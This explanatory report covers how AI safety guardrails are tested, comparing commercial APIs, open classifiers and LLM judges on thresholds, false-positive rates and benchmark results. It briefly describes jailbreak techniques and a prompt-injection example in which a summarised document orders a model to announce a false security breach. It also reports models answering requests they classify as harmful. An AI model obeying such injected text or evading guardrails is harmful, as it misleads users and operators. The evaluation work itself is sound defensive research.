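# Evaluating AI safety guardrails as deployed and under controlled, uniform conditions

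## What is a safety guardrail, and how is one tested?

A safety guardrail is a component outside an AI system's main model that inspects requests or responses and allows, flags or blocks them. Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes the model itself, whereas an operator can add, replace or switch off a guardrail without changing the model. Companies sell some guardrails as hosted services and publish others as downloadable files. Anyone with access to a general-purpose language model can also make one by writing a prompt.

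To test a guardrail, an evaluator sends it texts known to be harmful or harmless and counts how many of each it flags. A classifier in use comes with a wrapper, which consists of text processing, a prompt template, a policy, a threshold and a rule that turns the classifier's score into an action. Unless the evaluator removes the wrapper, the test result reflects both the wrapper and the classifier.

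### The path of a request

AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes how guardrails filter text on Bedrock, Amazon's hosting service for AI models. When someone types a question into a company's customer-service assistant, for example, an input filter first checks the text against every policy the company has configured (harmful content, forbidden topics, listed words, personal data). It runs these checks in parallel to save time. If the text violates a policy, the user gets a message the company wrote in advance, and Bedrock discards the main model's work. Otherwise, the main model's answer goes to an output filter. If the answer violates a policy, Bedrock either sends the prewritten message instead or masks the sensitive details. An answer that passes reaches the application unchanged.

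Not every application has both filters. Lakera's *Guard API Endpoint*, the guide to a screening service now named Check Point AI Guardrails, recommends one check after the model answers and before the user sees the answer. It treats a separate input check as optional. Agents, models that act through tools such as email or web search, need more checkpoints. Microsoft offers four checkpoints for agents: the user's input, the agent's proposed tool call, the tool's response, and the final output.

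A guardrail can also flag content without blocking it. OpenAI's moderation endpoint returns labels and scores, and the application's code has to act on them. A developer can request those scores together with a generated answer, but OpenAI warns that the model still generates normally, so a harmful answer reaches the user unless the application checks the scores first. Lakera's service has a Detect mode that lets customers monitor detections without blocking anyone. In this mode the "flagged" field is always false, and the actual detections appear only in an optional breakdown. An evaluator who read only the "flagged" field would wrongly record that the guardrail detected nothing.

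### Three kinds of guardrail

A commercial guardrail API is a hosted service that takes a customer's text and returns a verdict or scores. OpenAI's endpoint returns an overall flag, plus a yes or no and a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories. Microsoft says Azure AI Content Safety sorts content into hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grades each at four severity levels from safe to high. Evaluators see little beyond this output. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists the kinds of training data and some accuracy figures, but outsiders cannot run the model themselves or see what happens to a text before it reaches the classifier.

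Vendors differ in how much they let an evaluator set. With OpenAI, the evaluator mainly sets the cut-off applied to the scores; with Lakera, the evaluator can also choose which detectors run and how sensitive they are. Keeping the service fixed is harder. OpenAI lets callers request a dated model name instead of the "latest" alias, and Lakera returns information about the software build on request, but AWS automatically updates the models under its guardrails. Even with a dated name, the evaluator has to trust that the vendor hasn't changed the model behind it.

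An open classifier has published weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so an evaluator can download it and run the same file for years. A current example is Qwen3Guard, described by Alibaba's Qwen Team in its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which comes in three sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Its generative version receives a fixed instruction containing the policy, the harm categories and the conversation, and writes a label of safe, controversial or unsafe. It also gives a harm category and, when checking a response, states whether the main model refused. Llama Guard, Meta's series, works in a similar way with the labels "safe" and "unsafe". Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* explains how to get a score from it by treating the probability the model assigns to the first piece of text it would write as the probability of "unsafe".

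An evaluator can see an open classifier's template, scores and serving software, and hold them constant. The policy is harder to change. Anyone can edit the categories in Qwen3Guard's instruction, but the Qwen Team trained the model on more than 1.19 million samples labelled under the team's own policy, and that training fixed much of what the model treats as unsafe. Traditional classifiers, including those behind OpenAI's moderation endpoint, do not take the written policy as an input. They infer it from labelled examples, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains.

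An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to decide whether a text is harmful. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), an independent comparison of 33 guardrails, included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 among its LLM judges. The evaluator writes the whole policy and chooses the form of the answer. An open-weight judge such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b can be kept fixed on the evaluator's own machine, while a hosted one can change. A hosted judge may also refuse the task in writing, or the host's own filter may stop the request (a provider block). A reply with no readable allow-or-flag decision is a missing verdict, and the evaluator has to decide how to count it.

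Some newer models fall between these kinds. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard has open weights but takes a written policy at run time and reasons through it before giving a verdict. Shieldstral, which Mistral presented in August in *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), also accepts a plain-language policy and returns a single continuous safety score. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) call this in-context policy guardrailing, as opposed to guardrailing with a fixed taxonomy, and they test general models on it too. This approach is useful to evaluators, who can give two systems the same policy, word for word, and measure whether they apply it equally well.

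### Harmful content, jailbreaks and prompt injections

Vendors build guardrails for different detection tasks, and a test for one task can be nearly meaningless for a system built for another.

Content moderation assesses whether a text is itself harmful, such as a request for help with a crime or an answer that supplies the help. Queries and responses need to be judged separately. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese-language benchmark, distinguishes a risky query from a violating response, so a dangerous question followed by a clean refusal counts as a safe exchange. An ambiguous question can also draw out a harmful answer. A filter that is good at recognising dangerous questions may therefore not be good at recognising dangerous answers.

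Jailbreak detection looks for a user's attempts to get around the main model's rules, for instance by assigning it a persona without restrictions, pasting in an invented conversation, or writing in code. In prompt injection, the attacker is typically a third party who hides instructions in material that the model will read on the user's behalf. Microsoft's *Prompt Shields*, which covers both, gives the example of an innocent user who asks for a summary of a document containing an order to announce on the company blog that the company's security has been breached. These terms are not used consistently, and Microsoft also uses "injection" for user attacks, so it is safer to classify attacks by who the attacker is and where the text enters.

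OpenAI's 13 moderation categories include neither attack. Qwen3Guard has a jailbreak category, but only for inputs, and it classifies outputs by the harm they might cause. Sending jailbreaks to a pure content filter is therefore a fair test of whether it can recognise disguised harmful content, but not of whether it can detect jailbreaks.

Evaluators also disagree about which prompts to label as attacks. Microsoft lists the message "I want us to only talk in URL encoding" as an attack, though it asks for nothing harmful. Waibl and colleagues label a harmless request in a jailbreak wrapper as harmless, because they want to measure detection of harmful intent, not of suspicious form. If a detector followed Microsoft's definition, it would be right to flag many such prompts under that definition, but Waibl and colleagues would count those flags as false positives. An operator who wants to stop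 people from probing the system may prefer Microsoft's stricter definition, while one whose customers write odd but innocent prompts probably will not.

### What a test can be about

An evaluator can test the classifier on its own by feeding text straight into the model and reading the score. This requires access to the weights, so it works for classifiers and LLM judges with open weights, though a judge always needs some prompt.

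Testing the configured service means testing the classifier together with its text processing, policy and threshold. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* describes a direct way to do this, with a call that sends any text through a customer's guardrail without invoking the main model. Testers should check the configuration carefully before they interpret the result. For example, if a request to Lakera names no project, the service uses a default policy with every detector at its strictest setting. Lakera advises customers to choose or configure another policy before they integrate the service.

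A test of the whole application submits requests as a user would and examines the final output. The main model's own refusals count towards the result, so the application may score well even if the guardrail contributes little. Settings can also affect the result. In Microsoft's system, a guardrail assigned to an agent fully overrides the one on the underlying model, so the results of testing the model alone would not apply to the agent.

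Many well-known safety benchmarks test the main model rather than a guardrail. Waibl and colleagues put HarmBench and JailbreakBench in this group, since both measure whether a model refuses harmful requests or attacks on it succeed. Researchers sometimes run prompts from these benchmarks through a guardrail and report its accuracy. But attackers typically tuned those prompts against a particular model, so the guardrail's score partly depends on which model that was.

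When an application is tested, another model usually decides whether each answer was harmful, because there can be thousands of answers. This is the second role of an LLM judge, and "grader" is a clearer name for it. A grader's mistakes change the reported results, while a guardrail's mistakes let harm through or block innocent users. Specialised classifiers can also serve as both guardrails and graders. *The Forgotten Shield* (2026) uses Qwen3Guard-8B to grade the safety of medical models' answers, and *SalamahBench* (2026) uses the same model family to grade Arabic answers. Yang and colleagues audit seven graders against reference labels. Several models produced the labels, and three human experts checked samples of them. The risk of grading errors is greatest when the same model, or a closely related one, both filters and grades. It will probably miss the same harm as a grader that it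 missed as a filter, and the application then gets full marks on those items.

### Detection rate, false-positive rate and threshold

Two rates describe most results. The detection rate is the share of harmful test items that the guardrail flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. The counts below are invented, but the test size is realistic, since Waibl and colleagues' set of requests has 100 prompts in each harm category and 300 harmless ones. In this example, the guardrail flags any prompt that scores at or above its threshold.

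| Test prompts | Flagged at threshold 0.5 | Allowed at 0.5 | Flagged at threshold 0.3 | Allowed at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful | 90 | 10 | 96 | 4 |
| 300 harmless | 6 | 294 | 30 | 270 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the detection rate is 90/100, or 90%, and the false-positive rate is 6/300, or 2%. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 raises them to 96% and 10%, so the same model catches six more harmful prompts but raises 24 more false alarms. Each pair of rates is an operating point of the classifier. Two classifiers rarely use the same scale, so a score of 0.5 from one may not mean the same as a 0.5 from the other. A fair comparison therefore sets their thresholds so that their false-positive rates match.

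Vendors offer this choice in different ways. Lakera's *Policies* defines four sensitivity levels, from the lenient L1 to the "paranoid" L4, which is the default. A separate endpoint returns each detector's confidence level without a decision, so an evaluator can work out what every setting would have flagged. Qwen3Guard uses the same weights for two operating points, a strict mode that counts "controversial" as unsafe and a loose mode that counts it as safe. On Azure, the customer picks the lowest severity to flag. The documentation confusingly labels the "low" setting least restrictive, although that setting flags the most. An LLM judge that answers only yes or no has a single operating point, and changing it requires rewriting the prompt.

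Small tests give imprecise estimates. If a guardrail catches 90 of 100 harmful prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 83% to 94%, so another guardrail that catches 93 could easily be no better. The 2% false-positive rate has an interval from about 1% to 4%.

Guardrail papers often report one number instead of two, the F1 score. It combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

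F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + false alarms + misses)

At the 0.5 threshold this gives 180/(180 + 6 + 10), or about 0.92. If the evaluator had used 3,000 harmless prompts instead of 300 and the guardrail had again flagged 2% of them, there would be 60 false alarms and F1 would fall to 180/(180 + 60 + 10), or 0.72, even though the guardrail behaved the same way. F1 scores from tests with different mixes of harmful and harmless prompts are therefore not comparable. Precision can also be far lower in real traffic than on a benchmark, because harmful requests are usually much rarer than one in four.

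### As-deployed and controlled evaluation

An as-deployed evaluation tests the whole service or application as customers or users encounter it. The vendor's text processing, policy, threshold and blocking rule all stay in place, so the score reflects their combined performance.

A controlled evaluation tests systems under some of the same conditions, such as the same policy, false-positive rate, input format or serving hardware. The evaluator can then attribute remaining differences in scores to whatever still varies, ideally the classifier.

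Studies often combine testing guardrails as deployed with testing them under uniform conditions. For example, Waibl and colleagues gave all their general-purpose models the same prompt but tested each specialised guard model with the input format its developers designed for it.

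## Which question does each test design answer?

A guardrail's score depends on the guardrail and on the conditions of the test. As a function, a test result looks like this:

result = f(classifier, preprocessing, policy, threshold, post-processing, serving conditions, test set, date)

The first five items are the classifier and its wrapper. Preprocessing covers the text processing and the prompt template, and post-processing is the rule that turns a yes or no into an action, sometimes after combining several detectors. For one request x and one detector:

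action(x) = post-process( score( preprocess(x), policy ) ≥ threshold )

Serving conditions include the hardware, numerical precision, length limits and time-outs. The test set includes labels and the evaluator's rule for interpreting each reply. The date is on the list because a vendor can change a hosted service without renaming it.

Even the test harness, the code that feeds in the items and reads the verdicts, can change a guardrail's score. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a paper on a small guardrail against jailbreaks and prompt injection, ran the same model through two harnesses. On 945 model replies, one harness produced fifteen more false alarms and one more miss than the other, and its precision was 0.568 instead of 0.689. Those figures fit 50 correct flags out of 88 in that harness and 51 out of 74 in the other.

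A guardrail can even appear to have opposite faults in different tests. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for models that reason in writing before they answer, reports that Google's ShieldGemma classifiers have a much higher false-positive rate than miss rate, and calls this severe over-refusal. But when Waibl and colleagues tested ShieldGemma-2B on ordinary requests, it flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts and caught only 18% of the harmful ones. The two teams used different texts, and their prompts and thresholds may also have differed, so we can't tell from the scores alone why the results disagree.

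Researchers who test fingerprint and face recognition have the same problem. Wayman, Possolo and Mansfield write in *Fundamental issues in biometric performance testing* that a performance test "measures everything involved in the test". They took the idea from the physicist Pierre Duhem, who argued that an experiment never tests one hypothesis alone. A failed prediction shows that at least one of the assumptions behind it is wrong, but not which one.

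### Joint effects and single causes

In an as-deployed comparison, evaluators send every product the same test set at about the same time, so the difference between two products' scores is the combined effect of everything that differs between them. This design answers the question "Which product should I buy today?"

A controlled evaluation that varies only one item can answer "Which classifier is better, and why?", but it can attribute a difference only to the item that varied. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which describes a filter meant to stop coding assistants from leaking confidential data, provides an example in two parts. In the first, the researchers kept one model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, and varied the form of the policy. One condition replaced the policy with Wikipedia text of the same length, to check that any benefit came from the policy's content and not from a longer prompt. In the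 second, they kept the policy and a set of 927 test prompts fixed and compared four models, all hosted on Amazon Bedrock.

The second part can show which model applies this policy best. It can't show whether that model does better because of its size, training data or architecture, because the four models differ in all three. Isolating the effect of any one of these requires another experiment, such as training two models that differ only in their data.

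### How a ranking can reverse

The numbers in this example are invented. Two vendors sell guards A and B. An evaluator tests both at the vendors' default settings, then again with both set to a 1% false-positive rate.

| Setting | A: detection rate | A: false-positive rate | B: detection rate | B: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor defaults | 90% | 8% | 80% | 1% |
| Both set to 1% false positives | 74% | 1% | 80% | 1% |

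Guardrail A catches more than guardrail B at their default thresholds, but B catches more when both are set to B's false-positive rate. A leads at the defaults because its vendor chose a more sensitive threshold.

Both rows are correct, and which one matters depends on what the buyer can change. Suppose a company gets 10,000 requests a day, 100 of them harmful. At the defaults, A would stop 90 harmful requests and wrongly block 792 harmless ones, while B would stop 80 and wrongly block 99. A would therefore stop ten more harmful requests a day but raise 693 more false alarms. A company whose filter only sends cases to a large review team might accept that, but one that blocks paying customers probably wouldn't. If the company can adjust A's threshold and wants no more than 1% false alarms, the second row applies and B is the better choice.

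The ranking at a 1% false-positive rate needn't hold at other rates either. Suppose B catches 88% when set to 8% false positives. A is then slightly better at 8% and clearly worse at 1%, so which classifier is better depends on what false-positive rate is tolerable.

Two guards need to be matched only when one has both more detections and more false alarms than the other, as A does here. In Waibl and colleagues' test of harmful requests, Lakera's default policy caught 89.6% with a false positive rate of 20.3%, while the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b caught 93.5% with a rate of 0.3%. Lakera's default is already its strictest setting, and making its detectors less sensitive can only remove flags, so no other setting would have caught more than 89.6% of those prompts. Matching the two guards by sensitivity would therefore not change their order on this test set.

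### Why a threshold of 0.5 is not a common setting

A score of 0.5 can mean different things for two classifiers, partly because their training data can contain different proportions of harmful texts. Suppose a text contains wording that is ten times as common in harmful texts as in harmless ones. A well-calibrated classifier multiplies the prior odds of harm by ten. If half of the texts in its training data were harmful, the prior odds are 1 to 1, the new odds are 10 to 1, and the score is 10/11, or 0.91. If only 5% were harmful, the prior odds are 1 to 19, the new odds are 10 to 19, and the score is 10/29, or 0.34. At a threshold of 0.5, a classifier trained on the first mix would flag the text and one trained on the second would not, even though both multiplied the odds by the same factor.

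To match operating points, the evaluator sets each threshold from data. For a 1% false-positive rate on 3,000 harmless prompts, the evaluator sorts the scores and sets the threshold at the 30th highest, so that exactly 30 prompts reach it. The evaluator should then measure both rates on other prompts, because a threshold will look slightly too good on the set it was fitted to. The 95% confidence interval around a 1% rate runs from about 0.3% to 2.9% with 300 harmless prompts, and from 0.7% to 1.4% with 3,000.

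The mathematics behind this matching is old, and *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies it to guardrails. For a fixed stream of requests and fixed information about each one, every tolerated miss rate has a lowest attainable false-positive rate. These pairs form a curve that no rule, ensemble or wrapper can beat without new information, such as earlier messages in the conversation. An as-deployed test therefore gives one operating point per product, whereas a controlled test with access to scores can trace a range of them.

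Evaluators make a similar choice when a classifier returns labels instead of scores. Waibl and colleagues used Qwen3Guard-8B's strict mode, which caught 94.9% and ranked first of 24 systems on requests. In loose mode, it would have caught 82.3% and ranked 17th.

### Why the effects of components need not add up

If a product beats its rival by ten points, there is usually no single correct way to divide those points among its components. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a word list alone catches 30 of 100 harmful prompts and a classifier alone catches 80, with 25 prompts caught by both. Together they catch 85. The word list adds 30 points if it is counted first and five if it is counted second, and neither figure is more correct than the other. Components can also depend on each other. A step that decodes disguised text catches nothing by itself, but it may let a classifier recognise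 prompts it would otherwise miss.

Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide real cases in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, which tests guardrails that decide whether an AI agent has permission for an action, such as viewing a folder. They combined reviewers so that an action went ahead only if all of them allowed it. One reviewer, gpt-oss-safeguard, wrongly refused 174 of 767 permitted requests and wrongly approved at most 18 of 448 forbidden ones when used alone. It was nearly useless as a second check after Qwen3.5-27B, where it removed that model's only wrong approval but vetoed 171 permitted requests. It would be very valuable after the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, because it would remove at least 243 of that model's 261 wrong approvals.

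A change in output format also had different effects on the two Qwen models. When the researchers asked for a detailed structured verdict, the 9B model gave no usable decision on 117 to 124 of 160 inputs, depending on the run, and the 27B model on 48 to 50. Forcing the output into a fixed schema solved the problem for both. This recovered more than twice as many decisions on the smaller model, so an evaluator who had tested only one model could not have predicted the effect on the other.

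Even the direction of an effect can change with the test conditions. Wayman and colleagues cite a US government test of fingerprint software in which one package did better on the first database than on the second, while another did the reverse. A controlled test measures a component's effect only under the conditions the evaluator fixed, so a broader claim requires repeating the comparison under other conditions.

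### Why a closed API cannot be fully controlled

Evaluators who run an open classifier on their own machine can set all eight items, except for any policy the developer trained into the weights. If they use a commercial guardrail API, they choose the test set and date, and usually a threshold or sensitivity level. The vendor controls preprocessing, serving conditions and often part of the post-processing.

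Suppose an evaluator compares such an API with an open classifier, using identical prompts and adjusting both to 1% false positives. The API's detection rate is five percentage points higher. Its classifier may be better, or the vendor may clean up odd characters before classification, or a second filter may catch what the first one misses. Adjusting the thresholds can't show which explanation is right, because the evaluator can't turn off the API's hidden steps or add them to the open classifier. This hybrid comparison controls the prompts and the false-positive rate but leaves everything else as deployed. It supports the claim that the service caught more than the open classifier when both were tuned to 1%, but not that the vendor has the better classifier.

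When an API returns only a yes or no, the evaluator can still match operating points by adjusting the other system's threshold. If the API flags 4% of harmless prompts, the evaluator sets the open classifier's threshold to flag 4% as well, and then compares detection rates. The result holds only at the false-positive rate that the API's vendor chose.

It is just as hard to test every model on a common policy. Zhang and colleagues wanted each model to read a full written policy and list every rule that a text violates. Guards with fixed categories or yes-or-no outputs can't do that, so the team wrote a second protocol that checks one rule at a time. This is easier because the model never has to read the whole rule set, but it takes more compute. The two protocols measure different abilities, even though they use the same policy and cases.

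Published weights don't guarantee controlled conditions either. Waibl and colleagues ran Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b through outside hosting companies, which set the serving conditions. They pinned model versions only where the provider allowed it. Their speed figures include network time for hosted systems but not for local models. To check whether this explained their finding that specialised guards are faster, they compared hosted systems alone, and the specialised ones were still about three times as fast on content moderation.

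Vendors could remove much of this limitation by letting outside evaluators run the classifier without its wrapper. Until then, researchers who include a closed API in a study can control only some conditions and should report which ones they could not control.

### The case for as-deployed testing, and the main objection

Customers buy the whole product, so they benefit if a vendor's text cleaning compensates for a mediocre classifier. A test that removes the cleaning would then underrate the product. Testing the whole product also exposes failures outside the classifier. For example, Jing and colleagues found unusable verdicts, each of which stopped the agent's action regardless of the model's assessment of the permission.

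The main objection to as-deployed tests is that their results leave differences unexplained. In one run of the same experiment, with Qwen3.5-9B, the structured format let through none of the 80 forbidden actions. But the model had correctly refused only 22 of them, and the other 58 were stopped only because the guardrail couldn't produce a usable verdict. Someone who saw only the score might credit the model's judgement and expect the same result in another format. More generally, a score without an explanation gives little guidance about what will happen after an update or in a different configuration.

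Defenders can reply that a buyer doesn't need the explanation to choose well, provided that the test measures both kinds of error. The fixed schema completed 71 of 80 permitted actions and let through no forbidden ones, while the structured format completed only 10 permitted actions. Any buyer would reject the structured format on those numbers without knowing about the format problem. This reply is convincing if the buyer will purchase soon and use the tested settings, but much weaker if the buyer plans to change them.

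It also assumes that the evaluator tested the configuration customers use, which is not always the vendor default. For example, results from testing Lakera's fallback policy apply to any customers who ignored the company's advice to set up another policy, and the evaluator should say so.

### The case for controlled testing, and the main objection

Controlled tests can help predict how a classifier will perform in new situations because they identify the causes of differences in performance. If one classifier separates harmful from harmless texts better than another under several policies and at several false-positive rates, there is good reason to expect it to do better in a future product. Other laboratories can also repeat controlled tests of open classifiers. Developers need this evidence most, because they have to decide whether to retrain the model, rewrite the policy or move the threshold.

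Critics object that uniform conditions can produce configurations nobody runs. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, for example, the developers presented model replies in isolation to treat all guards alike, and they concede that guards do not check replies this way in deployment. A shared prompt can also suit some models better than others. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy in classifying requests was about ten points higher with a longer prompt than with the short one that Waibl and colleagues gave to every general-purpose model. They also set reasoning to its minimum, arguing that a filter has to be fast and cheap. An operator with few requests and serious risks might well allow more reasoning.

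Defenders of controlled tests reply that an artificial condition does no harm if it isolates the cause in question, and that evaluators can choose realistic values for whatever they fix. How well this argument holds depends on what they fix. Equal false-positive rates are easy to defend, because a customer who can adjust the threshold could run that configuration. A uniform input template is harder to defend for specialised guards. Their developers trained each one on a particular format, so a test that uses a different template partly measures how well the guard copes with the wrong instructions. For this reason, *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* kept each guard's published prompt format, settings and way of reading verdicts. Comparisons of classifiers should normally match the operating point but let each model keep its own template.

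### Precedents in medicine and biometrics

Medical researchers have argued about the same choice since the 1950s. In 1967 the statisticians Daniel Schwartz and Joseph Lellouch complained that "most therapeutic trials are inadequately formulated" (quoted in *Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials*). They thought researchers were mixing up two purposes. Explanatory trials compare strictly defined treatments to gain understanding, while pragmatic trials are meant to help decide between treatments as doctors would actually give them.

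Their example, which *The differences and overlaps between explanatory and pragmatic controlled trials* retells, is a drug that patients take for 30 days before radiotherapy to make the tumour more sensitive. A pragmatic trial compares this with immediate radiotherapy, which is what patients would otherwise get, so the harm of waiting counts against the drug. An explanatory trial makes both groups wait 30 days, so that only the drug differs. Answering both questions in one trial requires three groups: immediate radiotherapy, delayed radiotherapy, and delayed radiotherapy with the drug.

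Guard A's default threshold is like the delay. It comes with the product, so it affects the buyer, but a researcher comparing classifiers must equalise it. The invented example also needs three measurements to answer both questions: A at its default threshold, A at 1% false positives, and B at 1% false positives.

Most trials are pragmatic in some respects and explanatory in others, so a later tool, PRECIS (2009), rates a trial on ten separate features, such as who may take part and how closely doctors must follow instructions. Guardrail studies can also mix the two approaches. For example, an evaluator can fix the threshold but leave the template alone and accept the vendor's serving conditions.

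Biometric testing adds a useful distinction within as-deployed testing. Mansfield and Wayman (2002), in *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices*, describe three types of evaluation:

- A technology evaluation runs competing algorithms on one stored database. Because the data are fixed, others can repeat it.
- A scenario evaluation tests complete systems, each with its own sensor, in a setting that models a real use. Others can repeat it only as far as they can control the setting.
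- An operational evaluation tests a complete system in its actual place of use, with its actual users. Others generally can't repeat it, and the tester often can't establish who was an impostor.

A controlled comparison of open classifiers resembles a technology evaluation. Sending benchmark prompts through a vendor's live service is closer to a scenario evaluation, because it tests the real product with artificial traffic. Only a study of a company's own traffic is an operational evaluation, and it requires the evaluator to determine which requests were harmful. The gap between controlled tests and operational use is widest for agents. Ray shows that when blocking an action changes what the agent tries next, scores on a fixed test set need not predict how the guardrail will perform.

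The standards bodies ISO/IEC (2012) kept the division in their biometric testing standard, which covers technology and scenario evaluation in one part and operational evaluation in another. Organisations can also use the evaluation types in sequence. According to the National Academies' *Biometric Recognition* (2010), Walt Disney World tested hand and finger scanners for its park entrances in four stages, starting with laboratory tests, then technology tests, scenario tests and operational evaluation.

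### Which design for which question?

People with different decisions to make need different designs, and one person may need both.

| Who asks | Question | Suitable design | Conditions to fix or record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Which product should I buy today? | As-deployed | Settings the buyer will use; prompts that resemble the buyer's traffic |
| Buyer | Should I change the sensitivity of the product I have? | Controlled, within one service | Same prompts, tested close together in time; only the sensitivity varies |
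| Researcher | Which classifier separates harmful from harmless texts better? | Controlled, with open classifiers | Same test set, policy and false-positive rate; each model's own template |
| Researcher | Does the wording of the policy matter? | Controlled | One model, several versions of the policy |
| Vendor | Which part of our guardrail should we improve? | Controlled, with access to every part | One part varies at a time, then pairs of parts, to find effects that don't add up |
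| Vendor | Is our service better than a competitor's? | Hybrid | Same prompts and false-positive rate; a list of what stayed hidden |
| Regulator | Does this service meet a required minimum? | As-deployed | Exact configuration and date; both error rates |
| Regulator | Why did a service fail? | Controlled, with the vendor's cooperation | Access to the hidden parts, and the version that failed |

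## What have comparisons of APIs, open classifiers and LLM judges found?

The best open classifiers and the best LLM judges now catch 93 to 95% of plainly worded harmful requests. The few commercial guardrail APIs tested alongside them caught fewer, and one also raised many more false alarms. LLM judges have done better on jailbreaks, and two dedicated detectors have done better on prompt injection.

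Most of this evidence comes from one benchmark, BELLS-O. Earlier studies reached different conclusions, partly because they tested other systems on other tasks. Almost all comparisons use the same test items for every system, but few also use the same policy, threshold or hardware.

### Audits of cloud moderation services

Independent audits of commercial APIs began with hate speech. In *Watching the Watchers*, Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer (2024) sent four datasets to moderation services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. All four had trouble with implicit hate speech, which demeans a group without slurs or open insults. Amazon's service did so well on one public set of online comments that the researchers suspected Amazon had trained on it, which outsiders can't check for a closed service.

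In a later, larger audit, *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) added Perspective, a service from a Google subsidiary, and sent more than five million queries to the five services between March and August 2024. Half the texts in each dataset were hateful and half were harmless. Because the services divide hate speech into different categories, the researchers picked the categories that best fitted each dataset's labels and used the highest score among them. All five services were therefore tested on the same texts with the same matching rule, but the results still include the effects of each vendor's hidden processing.

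Results depended heavily on the type of text. Amazon's service caught 91.9% of the hateful texts in Civil Comments, which contains long comments with explicit hate speech. It caught only 48.1% in ToxiGen, a set of partly machine-written texts in which the hate is implicit. Its false-positive rate was about 7% on both.

The 2025 audit also shows that accuracy at a single threshold can hide a difference between classifiers. On ToxiGen, Google's service and Perspective had similar accuracy, 62.7% and 61.6%, but made different errors. Google's service caught 64.5% of the hateful texts and flagged 39.1% of the harmless ones, while Perspective caught 24.6% and flagged 1.2%. Hartmann and colleagues also computed the AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold and is the probability that a random hateful text gets a higher score than a random harmless one. It was 82.9% for Perspective and 65.0% for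 Google. Perspective's scores separated the two kinds of text much better, so a customer who lowered its threshold could have caught far more hate speech.

In both audits, the researchers changed only the group named in a sentence, for instance from a majority to a minority, and compared the two scores. This works even on a closed service because the hidden processing is the same for both sentences, so the group term must cause any difference. In the 2024 audit, sentences about most minorities scored as more toxic than the same sentences about the majority. The effects were mostly small, and Hartmann and colleagues found the strongest for LGBTQ+ people. Errors on whole texts could be much larger. In the 2025 audit, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, although half of them were harmless.

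The audits included no open classifiers or LLM judges, so they can't show how commercial APIs compare with either. They also predate the OpenAI moderation model that later studies tested.

### BELLS and the case for simply asking a general model

In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) compared five specialised guardrail systems with six general-purpose models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they asked whether prompts were harmful. Their benchmark, BELLS, has 990 harmless, borderline and harmful prompts, plus more than 5,000 versions disguised with jailbreak techniques. All six general-purpose models scored higher than the specialised systems on a measure that combined detection and false alarms.

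| System | Direct harmful prompts caught | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| NeMo (NVIDIA) | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| LangKit (WhyLabs) | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% |
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |
| LLM Guard (Protect AI) | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |

The paper's main table seems to have the headings of its two detection columns swapped. In the paper's breakdown by type of harm, LLM Guard detects almost none of the direct requests, so the rates here follow that breakdown.

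These results are weaker evidence against specialised guardrails than they look. Prompt Guard and LLM Guard are designed to detect attacks, so they would not necessarily flag a plain question about making a bomb. Mariaccia and colleagues included such questions because they regard misuse detection as one general ability. An operator who wants a single filter for everything may agree, but the low rates are little evidence of how well those two tools detect attacks. NeMo, the best of the five, was GPT-3.5 with an elaborate prompt, so it was arguably an LLM judge. Lakera Guard was the only closed commercial product.

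Llama Guard 4, which Meta built for content moderation, was a fairer comparison. In a separate test on direct requests, it caught about 63% on average across the harm categories, less than any of the six general models. GPT-4 may have had a small advantage because the researchers also used it to label prompts, though they kept a separate evaluation set to guard against this.

Mariaccia and colleagues also found that models often answer requests that they themselves classify as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of such requests, and Mistral Large answered more than half. Asking the same model to classify each request before answering it could therefore stop some harmful answers, but this requires an extra call.

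### How BELLS-O works

Waibl and colleagues built BELLS-O, the successor to BELLS, which measures detection, false alarms, speed and cost for 33 systems from 17 developers. They ran every system through the same harness. They tested each specialised guard only on its main purpose, except Lakera Guard, which covers both content moderation and attacks.

For content moderation, 24 systems classified 1,400 requests (1,100 harmful and 300 harmless), and 23 classified 1,300 request-answer pairs. All LLM judges got the same one-line instruction to reply 1 for harmful and 0 for benign, while guard models used their native formats and built-in policies. The researchers did not match false-positive rates across systems.

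A test set can favour one system even when every system gets the same items, and this one needed a correction for that reason. People wrote some of the harmful requests, others came from existing datasets, and an uncensored Mistral model generated the remaining 380. In the first run, the small model Ministral-3B had a detection rate of about 97%, well ahead of the other systems, and the researchers suspected that it recognised the style of a related model. After they had an unrelated model rephrase the 380 requests, Ministral-3B's detection rate fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much.

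The team ran the content moderation tests five times. Scores barely changed between runs, so most of the uncertainty comes from the limited number of prompts. For example, a system that flagged none of the 300 harmless requests could still have an actual false-positive rate of up to 1.3%.

### Content moderation: a tie at the top

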